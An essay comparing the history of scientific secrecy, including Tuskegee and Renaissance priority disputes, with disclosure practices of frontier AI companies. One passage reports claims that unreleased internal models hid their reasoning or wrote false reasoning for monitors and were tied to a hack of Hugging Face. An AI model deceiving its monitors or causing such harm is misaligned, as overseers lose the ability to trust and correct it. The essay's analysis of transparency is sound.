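# What the history of scientific secrecy suggests about disclosure norms in frontier AI

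## What is scientific secrecy, and how does openness correct errors?

Scientific secrecy is the deliberate withholding of scientific or technical knowledge from people who could use it, test it or be harmed by not having it. Scientists have withheld results to secure credit, companies to make money, and governments to keep them from enemies. Some researchers have withheld work because they feared misuse, and institutions of all kinds have hidden information to avoid blame. Each field develops its own secrecy regime, meaning the rules, incentives and institutions that determine what stays hidden. The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) are now developing theirs. Their disclosure norms (shared expectations or rules about what a developer must reveal, to whom and when) are new, but we can compare them with the long record of older fields.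 For each older regime, it is useful to know whether people found and corrected its errors, and whether those exposed to a hazard learned of it.

### Four questions about a secret

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele defined a secret as information that one party intentionally conceals from another. The legal scholar David Pozen started from that definition in *Deep Secrecy* (2010) and sorted state secrets by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it. Slightly different questions are more useful for comparing an AI company with a weapons laboratory or a chemical firm: what the holder withholds, from whom, for how long, and who decides.

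A secret may contain method information or hazard information. Method information, such as a design, an algorithm, or the weights of an AI model (the trained numbers that make it work), lets others reproduce a capability. Hazard information, such as test results and accident reports, shows that something can cause harm or has already done so. The two can overlap, since a full account of how a lock failed can also show people how to open it. But a good reason to hide one often doesn't justify hiding the other. For example, a good reason to keep a bomb design secret does not justify hiding the radiation readings of the people who machined the parts.

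The holder of a secret can also conceal that it exists. Pozen, following Scheppele, calls this a deep secret. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance but not what anyone said there, the secret is shallow, and she can ask about it, complain or look for another job. She can't respond in any of these ways if she doesn't know the meeting took place.

Who can see the information matters as much as what it contains. If a company hides a test result from competitors but shows it to a regulator, an outsider can still intervene, which isn't possible if the company tells only its lawyers. How long the secrecy lasts also matters. In *From ciphers to confidentiality*, Mario Biagioli interprets some scientists' secrecy as protection against rivals and referees who might take a claim before its author has secured it. Such secrecy can end with publication, but when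 a drug's side effect is kept secret, more patients are exposed to it every month.

The party that disclosure would embarrass often decides what stays secret. The historian of science Peter Galison points to the Reynolds case, in which the US Supreme Court accepted, without reading it, that an Air Force accident report was secret. He wants judges to read such material in private, as they already do in companies' technical disputes.

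### Merton's norms, and what historians found instead

The sociologist Robert Merton made the classic case for openness in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He described four norms that scientists hold themselves to. Nobody had codified them, so he inferred them from what scientists do, write and get indignant about.

Under universalism, scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, regardless of the claimant's race, nationality, religion or class. Communism, in Merton's non-political sense, means that findings belong to the community. A discoverer keeps little except recognition, and has to publish to get it; Merton calls secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". Merton attributed disinterestedness to scrutiny by fellow experts rather than to scientists' character. He thought fraud was rare in science because experts can check the results, which leaves a cheat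 little to gain, and he saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than other people. Organised scepticism means suspending judgement and testing every claim against evidence and logic, including claims protected by a church, a state or an economic interest.

Merton recognized that this protection has limits. Scientists mostly answer to colleagues who can check their work, while doctors and lawyers serve clients who usually can't. He expected scientists to have incentives to evade the norms when their relationship with laypeople became the important one, and he expected abuse of expert authority once control by peers stopped working. A firm that sells to the public and shows its research to no outside expert fits that description fairly well.

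Historians have since found much more secrecy in scientific practice than the norm of openness suggests. Vermeir and Margócsy (2012), in *States of Secrecy*, remark that the study of scientific secrecy began with a denial that it existed, and that secrecy became a major research topic only in the preceding 25 years. The work they survey finds secrecy nearly everywhere. Late medieval guilds treated craft knowledge as property. Sixteenth-century Spain used secrecy to guard its transatlantic trade, and colonial empires controlled the flow of maps and information about trade routes. Patents, now seen as an exchange of disclosure for protection, did not routinely require disclosure until after the American and French revolutions. More recently, the share of scientists who felt safe discussing their ongoing work with others fell from 50% in a 1966 survey to 26% by 1998.

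None of this quite refutes Merton. The survey concerned unfinished work, whereas his norm is about findings, and a norm can survive many breaches as long as people still feel they must justify them. But the evidence makes it hard to treat openness as the natural state of science and secrecy as something that soldiers and businessmen brought in from outside.

Vermeir and Margócsy also think that most of this history treats secrecy too narrowly, as a way to protect something valuable. Drawing on the sociologists Georg Simmel and Max Weber, they argue that secrecy orders social relations by separating insiders from outsiders and ranking the insiders. In their best example, a seventeenth-century letter, Henry Oldenburg sent Samuel Hartlib a secret and told him to share it only with the chemist Robert Boyle, who would surely tell only Lady Ranelagh. A reader can learn a lot from the letter about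 who trusted whom without knowing the secret.

Secrecy can make worthless content seem valuable, and alchemists who traded secrets were often disappointed by what they got in return. A hidden claim may therefore gain prestige without being tested. Vermeir and Margócsy add that a shared secret binds people most tightly when none of them can reveal it without risk to themselves. The people who know most about a hidden hazard may thus have the most to lose by reporting it.

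### How an error gets corrected

Merton's argument relies on fellow experts checking claims, but "openness" describes that process only loosely. An error gets corrected only if someone has access to the claim, is able to test it, wants to test it, and has a channel for reporting the fault. Someone else must then be obliged to act on the report.

Publication does not always make a finding accessible. Vermeir (2012), in *Openness versus secrecy*, argues that openness and secrecy are not true opposites, and observes that a flood of trivial or false data can hide a finding as well as withholding it can. The cigarette industry published large amounts of pseudoscience for that purpose. Even when people have access to something, they may not be able to test it. Vermeir and Margócsy mention genetically modified seed that buyers may plant but may not do research on.

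The motive to check other people's work is the weak point in ordinary science. In Merton's account, scientists work for recognition, which goes mainly to originality, so they have more reason to publish than to spend a year rechecking someone else's figures. Someone who finds an error can report it by writing to a journal, contacting a regulator or telling a superior. The obligation to act on such a report is easy to overlook, because scientists can abandon a false theory without one by no longer relying on it. But a harmful practice continues until someone with authority stops it.

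The chance of catching an error depends heavily on how many people check the work. Suppose an engineering firm publishes a stress calculation for a new bridge that contains a mistake. Each engineer who reads it has a 0.02 chance of spotting the mistake, independently of the others. All n readers miss it with probability 0.98ⁿ, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That probability is about 18% with ten readers, first exceeds 50% with 35, and reaches about 98% with two hundred.

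This calculation favours showing work to outsiders, but it assumes that they are as good at finding mistakes as insiders. If the firm has ten reviewers who can see all the underlying data, and each therefore has a 0.2 chance of catching the mistake, at least one will catch it about 89% of the time. A few reviewers with full access can therefore do nearly as well as a large number of outsiders who see only the paper.

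The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that readers find the mistake independently. In a modified example, the mistake is equally likely to be one of two kinds. The first is a slip that any trained engineer might notice, and each reader does so with probability 0.04. The second is part of an assumption that all the readers learned as students, and none of them notices it. Each reader's overall chance of finding the mistake is still 0.02. Ten readers now find it about 17% of the time, hardly worse than before. Two hundred find it only 50% of the time, and two thousand do no better. Shared assumptions barely reduce a small review team's chance of finding the mistake, but they remove most of the expected benefit of a large audience.

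The fault may also go unfixed after readers find it. If every report goes to one office that acts on one fault in ten, two hundred independent readers have a 98% chance of finding the fault, but the chance that it gets fixed is about 10%.

### The Tuskegee syphilis study

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed black men in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, to study untreated syphilis. The historian Susan Reverby (2022), in *An Opportunity of This Kind*, puts the number of recruits at about 624, of whom 427 had the disease. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study* describes the rubs, tonics and aspirin that the men mistook for treatment, and the Service's efforts to keep penicillin from them after it became widely available in the late 1940s.

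Doctors could read about the untreated men in the Tuskegee syphilis study, because researchers published 13 articles on it between 1936 and 1973, mostly in public health and venereal disease journals. A 1954 article reported that untreated syphilis cut life expectancy by about 17% for people aged 25 to 50. Paul Cornely, a public health leader at Howard University, taught the study to medical students, and neither he nor they objected.

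A few people objected to the Tuskegee study. In 1965 Irwin Schatz, a young cardiologist in Detroit, read one of the articles and sent its senior author three sentences of protest. The letter went to a co-author at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), which by then ran the study. She told her superiors that it was the first letter of its type and added, "I do not plan to answer this letter," according to Portside's *Irwin Schatz, 83, Rare Critic of Tuskegee Study, Is Dead*. The following year Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease cases in San Francisco, heard about the study from a colleague, asked for copies of the Service's reports and began to complain through government channels.

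Buxtun's persistence eventually led the CDC's director to call a meeting in February 1969 to decide whether the study should go on. Reverby's account of the meeting resembles the bridge example with the shared assumption left in. Everyone present was a physician or a statistician, apart from one sociologist from the foundation that paid for the men's burials. None of them was black, and none had training in medical ethics. They discussed the dangers of penicillin. One reviewer repeatedly insisted on a moral obligation to treat the men, according to Jay Katz's *Reservations About the Panel Report on Charge I*, an addendum to the later federal inquiry. The others did not take up his plea, and the study continued.

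A more varied committee might have done better, though Cornely's case is a reason for caution. He was a black activist who, by his own account, got "hot and bothered about injustice", yet he later said he had been blind to this one.

Publication did not fix the science either. Men in the control group who caught syphilis were still recorded as controls. By the time of the 1969 meeting, the sociologist could report to his foundation that almost all the syphilitic subjects had received at least some treatment on their own, although the study, then in its thirty-seventh year, was supposed to be of untreated syphilis.

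So doctors had access, the training to see what was wrong, and channels for complaint. But very few readers had the motive to complain, and the complaints went to the people who ran the study, who did not have to act on them. Buxtun gave his information to the Associated Press reporter Jean Heller, whose article appeared on 25 July 1972, and the public outcry that followed ended the study. Even then, Katz wrote, the medical profession and its journals mostly ignored the matter, and one journal's editorial scolded the press.

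The Tuskegee case proves that publication is not enough, but it is poor evidence that publication is useless, because Schatz learned of the study from a journal and Buxtun built his campaign on the Service's own reports. It also shows why we need to ask whom information is being kept from. Doctors could read that untreated men were dying early, but the investigators gave the men themselves no such warning. Reverby does find some evidence that the study's nurse told some of them what they had and helped them get treatment.

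### What the record leaves out

Historians know Tuskegee in this detail because it became a scandal. The Wall Street Journal found Schatz's letter in 1972 through a freedom of information request, and without the outcry the letter would probably still be in a file. The record still has gaps. After the 1969 meeting, the CDC sent two advisers to talk to the doctors of Macon County, where the men lived, and the document about that conversation is missing from the archives. The foundation left the study out of the histories of itself that it published in 1975 and 2005.

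A secret that never came out leaves much less evidence behind. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) points out that it is hard to request information without knowing that it exists, so requests are least likely to uncover the deepest secrets. Classified programmes are the obvious example, but a bad test result that a company quietly shelved would be another.

The resulting bias can favor either secrecy or openness. The record omits hazards that somebody hid successfully, which makes secrecy look safer than it was. It also omits most harmless secrets, because few people write about them, and that makes secrecy look worse. Published errors that no reader ever caught are missing too, which makes openness look more effective than it was. Nobody knows the net effect. A well-documented case can show that a particular failure is possible and at which step it happened, but a tally of famous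 cases cannot show how often secrecy hides an error, since it mostly measures what reporters and courts managed to uncover. Scheduled bulk releases of old files should be less skewed, although they will also lack whatever officials destroyed or never wrote down.

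## What do frontier AI developers publish, and what do they withhold?

Frontier AI companies publish a lot about what their models can do and very little about how they made them. They reveal even less about models they have not released.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed count of what developers disclose. It covers 13 companies that develop foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which people can build many products. Several of these companies are well behind the frontier. Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model, such as whether the company discloses the amount of training data. Two researchers answered each question separately and agreed 89% of the time before they discussed the rest. The flagships date from the first half of 2025, so companies may have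 changed their practices on individual items since then. The Index was published in a journal in 2026, and there does not seem to be a newer edition.

### How companies make their models

A model's architecture is its internal design, including how many trained numbers it contains and how they fit together. Only five of the 13 companies described their model's architecture in detail. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself.

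Companies are even more secretive about training data. Eight disclosed neither the size of their data nor its mix of languages and subjects, and gave outsiders no access to it. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed, although the press has reported many licensing deals.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is also usually secret. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed it, and only they said what their models cost (about $10 million for IBM's and $7–8 million for Writer's). Outside estimates suggest that the companies using the most compute disclose the least about it.

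OpenAI has become a little more open about training. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal training measurements for the first time and proposed that the industry use them to set common safety standards. They measure perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next word or word fragment, with lower values being better. According to a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026), the value was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and breakthrough abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics begin below 0.8. Standard perplexity can't fall below 1, so OpenAI must be using some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Outsiders can use such numbers to follow a company's progress, but not to copy its model.

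Companies reveal somewhat more about their algorithms. About half described the stages of training and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier editions of the Index. Only IBM released code that would let someone else train its model.

AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta let anyone download the weights of their flagship models. Outsiders can then run, test and modify the models, and the companies cannot take them back. But a company can release weights without explaining how it produced them. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged only about 30 out of 100 on the Index overall.

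### Safety tests and incidents

Many developers release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities, tests and risks. Twelve of the 13 companies in the Index published ability test results, which also help to sell the product. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Google was not among them. Fortune reported in April 2025 that the safety report for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks after the model, and an AI governance expert called the safety report "meager".

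Outsiders can't always check the test results that AI developers publish. Only IBM released the code and prompts needed to rerun its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were the only companies to publish evidence on how well their safeguards worked.

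The Index's total score combines information about methods and hazards, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other. The table shows the percentage of available marks that eight of the companies earned in six areas, according to Wan and colleagues. The first three areas are mostly about methods and the last three mostly about hazards.

| Company | Model information | Data properties | Compute | Risks | Safeguards | Monitoring after release |
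|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 71 |
| Anthropic | 25 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 57 |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 11 | 20 | 40 | 43 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 75 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 0 | 29 |
| DeepSeek | 75 | 20 | 44 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 75 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IBM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

OpenAI and Anthropic publish almost nothing about their methods and a fair amount about hazards, while DeepSeek and Alibaba do roughly the opposite. If the main purpose of disclosure is to warn people, OpenAI and Anthropic look much better in this table than their total scores of 35 and 46 suggest. However, a company gets the mark for publishing a risk evaluation even if it ran other tests and withheld the results.

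Public information about incidents is patchy. The Index's seven questions on monitoring after release include whether companies disclose major security incidents and cases of misuse. They also cover rewards for people who find flaws and legal protection for outside researchers. The average score on the seven questions was 43%, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship, so even a complete list of incidents would not show how often things go wrong.

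Some of this information goes to governments or other companies instead of the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on private disclosure. Private disclosure leaves users uninformed, even where a regulator can intervene.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

The Index scores one flagship model per company and leaves out developers that released nothing that year. It therefore can't measure secrecy about models that exist only inside a company, which by late 2026 were the most powerful ones.

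*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that researchers had found difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed their company could release such models safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several feared executives would put profit first.

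Neither company disputes this account in the replies Mills reports. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned a recent delay to training.

These models are what the previous section called a shallow secret, since outsiders know that they exist but not how many there are or what tests have found. 第一财经 notes that some people dismiss the companies' warnings as boastful marketing, and the alchemists' trade in secrets is a reason to take that suspicion seriously. But the unreleased models have also produced results that anyone with the training can check. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, so the models' mathematical ability is not in doubt. The reports that they deceive their monitors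 are much harder to check, because outsiders would need access to the models or the test records.

A model that a company keeps internal can still endanger people outside the company. Mills attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents to unreleased models. One was a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Developers usually publish a system card when they release the model it describes, so an unreleased model can harm people who have had no chance to read about its risks.

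### From a promise of openness to an embargo

When OpenAI launched in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. In its 2018 charter, it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and that sharing safety and policy research would become more important. In 2019, it initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

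When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of the technical report, citing safety and competition. In its charter, OpenAI had predicted that it would publish less for safety reasons, but hadn't mentioned competition as a reason. It did publish a system card for GPT-4, which fit the charter's plan to withhold methods while sharing safety work. Later cards were less detailed in places. Wan and colleagues point out that the GPT-4 card explained how OpenAI detected misuse and when it warned or banned users, while the card for its 2025 model o3 said much less about enforcement.

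Google DeepMind became more secretive later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory was making it harder to publish research. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and says researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the papers on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

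*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that, according to three former employees, DeepMind was reluctant to release studies that might help competitors or make Gemini compare badly with rival models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the laboratory also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. These are second-hand reports of what mostly unnamed people said, and they do not establish how many papers DeepMind stopped.

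If the claims are accurate, the withheld results matter more than the embargo. Other researchers eventually get a delayed method, but people who rely on a model may never learn of a weakness if the company never publishes the paper. The same is true of a weakness in a competitor's model, unless the researchers tell the competitor privately.

DeepMind may have lost some staff because of the stricter rules. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent, new data shows* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical employees at ten AI companies. In 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Zeki suggests that the publication rules made the laboratory less attractive to researchers. But current and former staff also mentioned large cash offers from rivals, shares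 in companies about to go public, and pressure to work on products, so it's unclear how much the rules contributed.

### Has disclosure declined?

Many researchers think the field is becoming less open. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes a mid-2026 meeting in San Francisco where an organiser warned that control of AI was moving "back behind closed doors". The Index scores seem at first to support this view, since the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41 in 2025.

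Much of that rise and fall may come from changes in how Wan and colleagues ran the Index. In 2023 they relied on public information about ten companies. In 2024, 14 companies wrote their own reports and revealed new facts in them. In 2025 only seven companies wrote their own, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, which scored about half as much on average as the companies' own reports. The researchers also changed all but nine of the 100 questions that year, often making them stricter.

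Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, AI21 Labs gained 41 points between 2023 and 2025, Amazon 27, Anthropic 10 and Google 1, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23. The average change was a gain of about seven points, even though the test was harder in 2025. OpenAI and Meta had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. So the evidence for a general decline since 2023 is weak, but OpenAI and Meta, two of the most influential developers, do seem to have become more secretive. For example, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named nobody in 2025, and Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4.

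Another way to measure openness is to count scientific papers. John Ioannidis, who studies how research works, and his colleagues did this in a July 2026 preprint on AI "unicorns", private companies worth over $1 billion. They searched for publications by all 317 AI unicorns that had existed between 1998 and 2025, and kept those on which a company researcher had played a leading part (许, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*). They were left with 2,077 publications, including 688 preprints. More than half of the companies had none, and in 2025 the unicorns produced about 0.1% of all AI papers. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

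Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face objects that Ioannidis and his colleagues didn't count blog posts and technical reports, where startups publish most of their work, often with code or data. He thinks the venue matters less than whether a company releases enough for others to verify its results. The objection is fair, but counting the GPT-4 report would raise OpenAI's total without making GPT-4 any easier to check. The study's choice of companies is a bigger problem here, because it excludes Google and Meta, which are not startups, and most of the 317 unicorns it includes do not develop frontier models.

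The papers that do appear at AI conferences have become much more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Researchers had begun to change their habits before four of the conferences introduced checklists that asked them to document their work, and the improvement didn't generally speed up afterwards.

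Coakley and colleagues also estimated the share of papers whose results other researchers could reproduce. They used the success rates from an earlier study, which had reproduced 86% of papers with open code and data and 33% of those with open data alone. In 2024, 64% of papers had open code and data and 27% had open data alone, which gives 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33, or about 64%. The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. An increase is believable, but the two success rates come from only 22 papers, and Coakley and colleagues counted code as open if a paper mentioned a link to it.

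A survey of published papers can't include the ones that a company decided not to submit, so companies could be growing more secretive even as their papers become more open. The share of papers with an author from industry has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021. Over roughly the same period, industry papers began to document their methods better than academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge, in which case sharing the code would do them little harm. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the funders acknowledged in papers and found a similar fall, with the industry-funded share at ten top conferences going from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas think companies may be moving to their own publishing channels, but their data end before the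 GPT-4 report and DeepMind's embargo.

### The reasons companies give

Competition is the most common reason for withholding information. Anthropic answered 27 of the Index's 100 questions by saying that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Patents offer little protection. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist quoted by 许, points out that Google patented parts of the transformer but nobody pays Google for the technology.

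Competition explains secrecy about methods better than secrecy about hazards. OpenAI and Anthropic compete intensely, yet they still publish risk tests. Wan and colleagues suspect that fear of lawsuits also contributes to secrecy, because a published risk could help an injured customer sue and a list of training data could help a copyright holder do so. They don't attribute this explanation to the companies.

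Google often gives both competitive and security reasons for withholding information. It told Wan and colleagues that figures for compute and model size could help both competitors and "bad actors" work out its methods. It withholds details of its training data partly to prevent poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where the company will collect it. These concerns are plausible, but when a company also has a commercial reason for secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether the security reason would have been enough on its own. Companies can sometimes discuss security without revealing much. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights from theft.

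The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to withhold a dangerous model's weights than its test results, which a company can often publish in outline. The effort of reporting is a more ordinary reason. One company declined to take part in the Index because its team was too busy, and Google said the industry had no standard way to report environmental effects.

IBM scored 95, so a company can answer nearly all of these questions and stay in business. Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy is largely a choice. But IBM sells to businesses that want assurances about what they are buying, and the model whose costs it disclosed was small. Its example suggests that OpenAI or Google could publish more about risks, but it is weaker evidence that they could reveal their training methods without losing an advantage.

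Companies do not usually say that they are protecting their reputation. The evidence for that motive at DeepMind comes from people who worked there.

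## Does competition to be first make researchers open or secretive?

Competition to be first makes researchers both secretive and open. They want priority, which is recognition for making a discovery before anyone else, and they can lose it by talking too early or publishing too late. They therefore tend to hide unfinished work, then publish quickly once they think it is safe to do so. How long they stay silent depends largely on whether they trust someone else to certify who had the result first.

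### Secret methods for the cubic equation

In sixteenth-century Italy, a mathematician could gain more by keeping a method secret than by publishing it. Mathematicians challenged each other to public contests, in which each set problems for the other, and a win could bring students, a patron or a teaching post. Early in the century Scipione del Ferro, a professor in Bologna, worked out how to solve equations such as x³ + 6x = 20. He published nothing, but he passed the method to a student, Antonio Fior. In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher in Venice, with thirty problems that all required del Ferro's method. Tartaglia found the method for himself just in time and won easily.

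The secret could survive such contests because an answer is much easier to check than to find. For an equation of the form x³ + px = q, the method amounts to this formula:

x = ∛(√(q²/4 + p³/27) + q/2) − ∛(√(q²/4 + p³/27) − q/2)

For x³ + 6x = 20, the formula gives x = 2. A judge who had never seen the formula could check the answer by calculating 8 + 12 = 20. Tartaglia could therefore prove that he had a method without revealing it.

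In 1539 Girolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, persuaded Tartaglia to tell him the method. By Tartaglia's account, Cardano swore never to publish it. Cardano extended the method to other cubic equations, and his assistant Ludovico Ferrari built on it to solve equations with a fourth power, but the promise kept all of this out of print. In 1543 Cardano and Ferrari visited Bologna and saw del Ferro's solution among his surviving papers. Cardano decided he was free to publish the method because del Ferro had found it first. He printed it in his *Ars Magna* in 1545, with credit to both del Ferro and Tartaglia. Tartaglia accused him of breaking his oath and spent the next few years fighting him and Ferrari in print.

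Tartaglia had reason to be angry, but his secrecy had been holding up other people's work as well as his own. It also hid a puzzle that contest judges would never have found, because they saw only answers. For x³ = 15x + 4, the corresponding formula involves the square root of −121, even though x = 4 is a solution. Cardano noticed the difficulty but could not explain it. Rafael Bombelli, who had studied Cardano's book, explained it in 1572 by setting out rules for what we now call complex numbers.

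### Claiming a discovery without revealing it

Seventeenth-century scientists could claim priority for a discovery before they were ready to publish it. A discoverer wrote the claim as a short sentence, scrambled its letters, and printed the result or sent it to colleagues. If a rival announced the same discovery while he was still working, he could unscramble the sentence and point to the date he had printed or sent the scrambled version.

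The Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens did this with Saturn's ring. On 5 March 1656, at the end of a pamphlet about Saturn's moon, he printed these letters, which are spaced here for legibility:

aaaaaaa ccccc d eeeee g h iiiiiii llll mm nnnnnnnnn oooo pp q rr s ttttt uuuuu

In 1659 Huygens revealed the Latin sentence: *Annulo cingitur, tenui, plano, nusquam cohaerente, ad eclipticam inclinato*. It means that a thin, flat ring surrounds Saturn, touches it nowhere, and is tilted to the ecliptic (the plane of the Earth's orbit).

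The 62 letters can be arranged in about 3.6 × 10⁶⁰ different ways, so nobody was going to find the sentence by trial and error. Huygens had protected his claim to the date of the discovery and committed himself to some details, such as the gap between ring and planet. But for three years other astronomers could not compare the ring with their own drawings of Saturn or look for observations that it failed to explain. Huygens did tell a correspondent, Jean Chapelain, in March 1658. Around that time Christopher Wren was working out a different theory of Saturn, which he dropped when he heard about the ring.

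An anagram could also secure priority for a mistake. In August 1610 Galileo sent out a scrambled claim about Saturn, and that November he revealed that it said the planet consisted of three bodies. His telescope was too weak to show the ring. Before Galileo gave the answer, the astronomer Johannes Kepler had rearranged the letters into an odd Latin line about two moons of Mars. Mars does have two moons, though nobody saw them until 1877. The same letters could thus support two unrelated claims, and a less honest man than Galileo might have waited to see which was true before revealing his answer.

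Galileo's other anagram of that year concerned the phases of Venus. He sent it on 11 December and revealed the solution three weeks later. *From ciphers to confidentiality* suggests that if a competitor had announced the phases before Galileo finished observing them, Galileo could have deciphered his anagram and claimed a discovery he had not yet completed.

A cryptographic hash, a procedure that turns any text into a number of fixed length (256 binary digits for the common SHA-256), is a better tool for the same job. A researcher adds a long random number to her claim, hashes the two together and publishes only the hash. Later she releases the claim and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The random number prevents a rival from testing likely sentences one by one. Finding two texts with the same hash would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, so she cannot swap one claim for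 another as Galileo could have.

Even so, readers of a hash learn nothing about whether the claim is true or what evidence supports it. They don't know whether the author has published ten hashes for ten contradictory claims and intends to reveal only the right one. The author may also never reveal the claim. In 1675 Robert Hooke, the Royal Society's curator of experiments, printed four of his discoveries as anagrams. He later published the solution to the one about elasticity, now known as Hooke's law, but left others scrambled. One of those gave the correct shape for "all manner of Arches for Building", which his contemporaries could have used, but the solution appeared in print only after his death.

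Academies let scientists deposit sealed notes as a variant of the anagram. The Royal Society began accepting them in 1668, and the Académie des sciences in Paris adopted them too. Unlike scientists who published anagrams, those who deposited notes weren't expected to reveal the contents eventually. In 1860 the Académie claimed the right to open unclaimed notes after a hundred years, and many are still sealed.

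### How journals rewarded publication

Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary, launched the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665. A journal gave an author a public date and an audience at the same time, so he no longer had to choose between securing the credit and explaining the discovery. Huygens used both an anagram and a plain description for the spring-regulated watch he invented in 1675. He sent Oldenburg the anagram on 30 January. Oldenburg replied that their friends were eager to see the invention, and on 20 February Huygens sent the description with permission to print it. He had kept the watch secret for three weeks, compared with three years for Saturn's ring.

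The journal did not end the quarrels. Hooke said he had invented such a watch first, and he attacked Oldenburg in print. Editors and referees have to see a claim before the public does, and they may leak it or take it. Biagioli therefore sees much of scientists' secrecy as self-protection rather than an expression of their values or a plan to make money. He argues that no system of priority can remove the risk. Sending an anagram to more people, for example, gave stronger evidence of its date but also made it more likely that somebody would crack it. Researchers can now publish a claim online almost instantly, but they still take months or years to develop it, and it can leak at any point before publication.

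Isaac Newton's long delay in publishing his work on calculus led to a dispute with Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. Newton developed his version in the mid-1660s and showed it to a few people. In 1677 Oldenburg forwarded Leibniz a letter in which Newton had hidden a claim as an anagram. The claim was that he could find the rates of change of varying quantities from an equation connecting them, and could also do the reverse. It left out the method, so Leibniz could not have learned calculus from it even if he had unscrambled the anagram. Leibniz published his own version in 1684, while Newton published no full account until 1704.

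By the time Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of plagiarism, most of the evidence was in private letters written decades earlier. Leibniz appealed to the Royal Society, even though Newton was its president. A committee of the Society took no evidence from Leibniz and in 1712 issued a report in Newton's favour, much of which Newton had drafted. The verdict persuaded few people who didn't already agree with it, and historians now generally think the two men discovered calculus independently. British mathematicians kept using Newton's notation for about a century, while those on the Continent made faster progress with Leibniz's.

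Later scientists gave most of the credit to whoever published first. In the 1840s John Couch Adams in Cambridge and Urbain Le Verrier in Paris each calculated where an unseen planet must be, but only Le Verrier published. After observers found Neptune, the French physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot told Adams, "The discovery belongs to him, who proclaimed and published it to all". Biot's rule gives scientists a strong reason to disclose finished results, but it also penalises anyone who takes an extra month to get them right.

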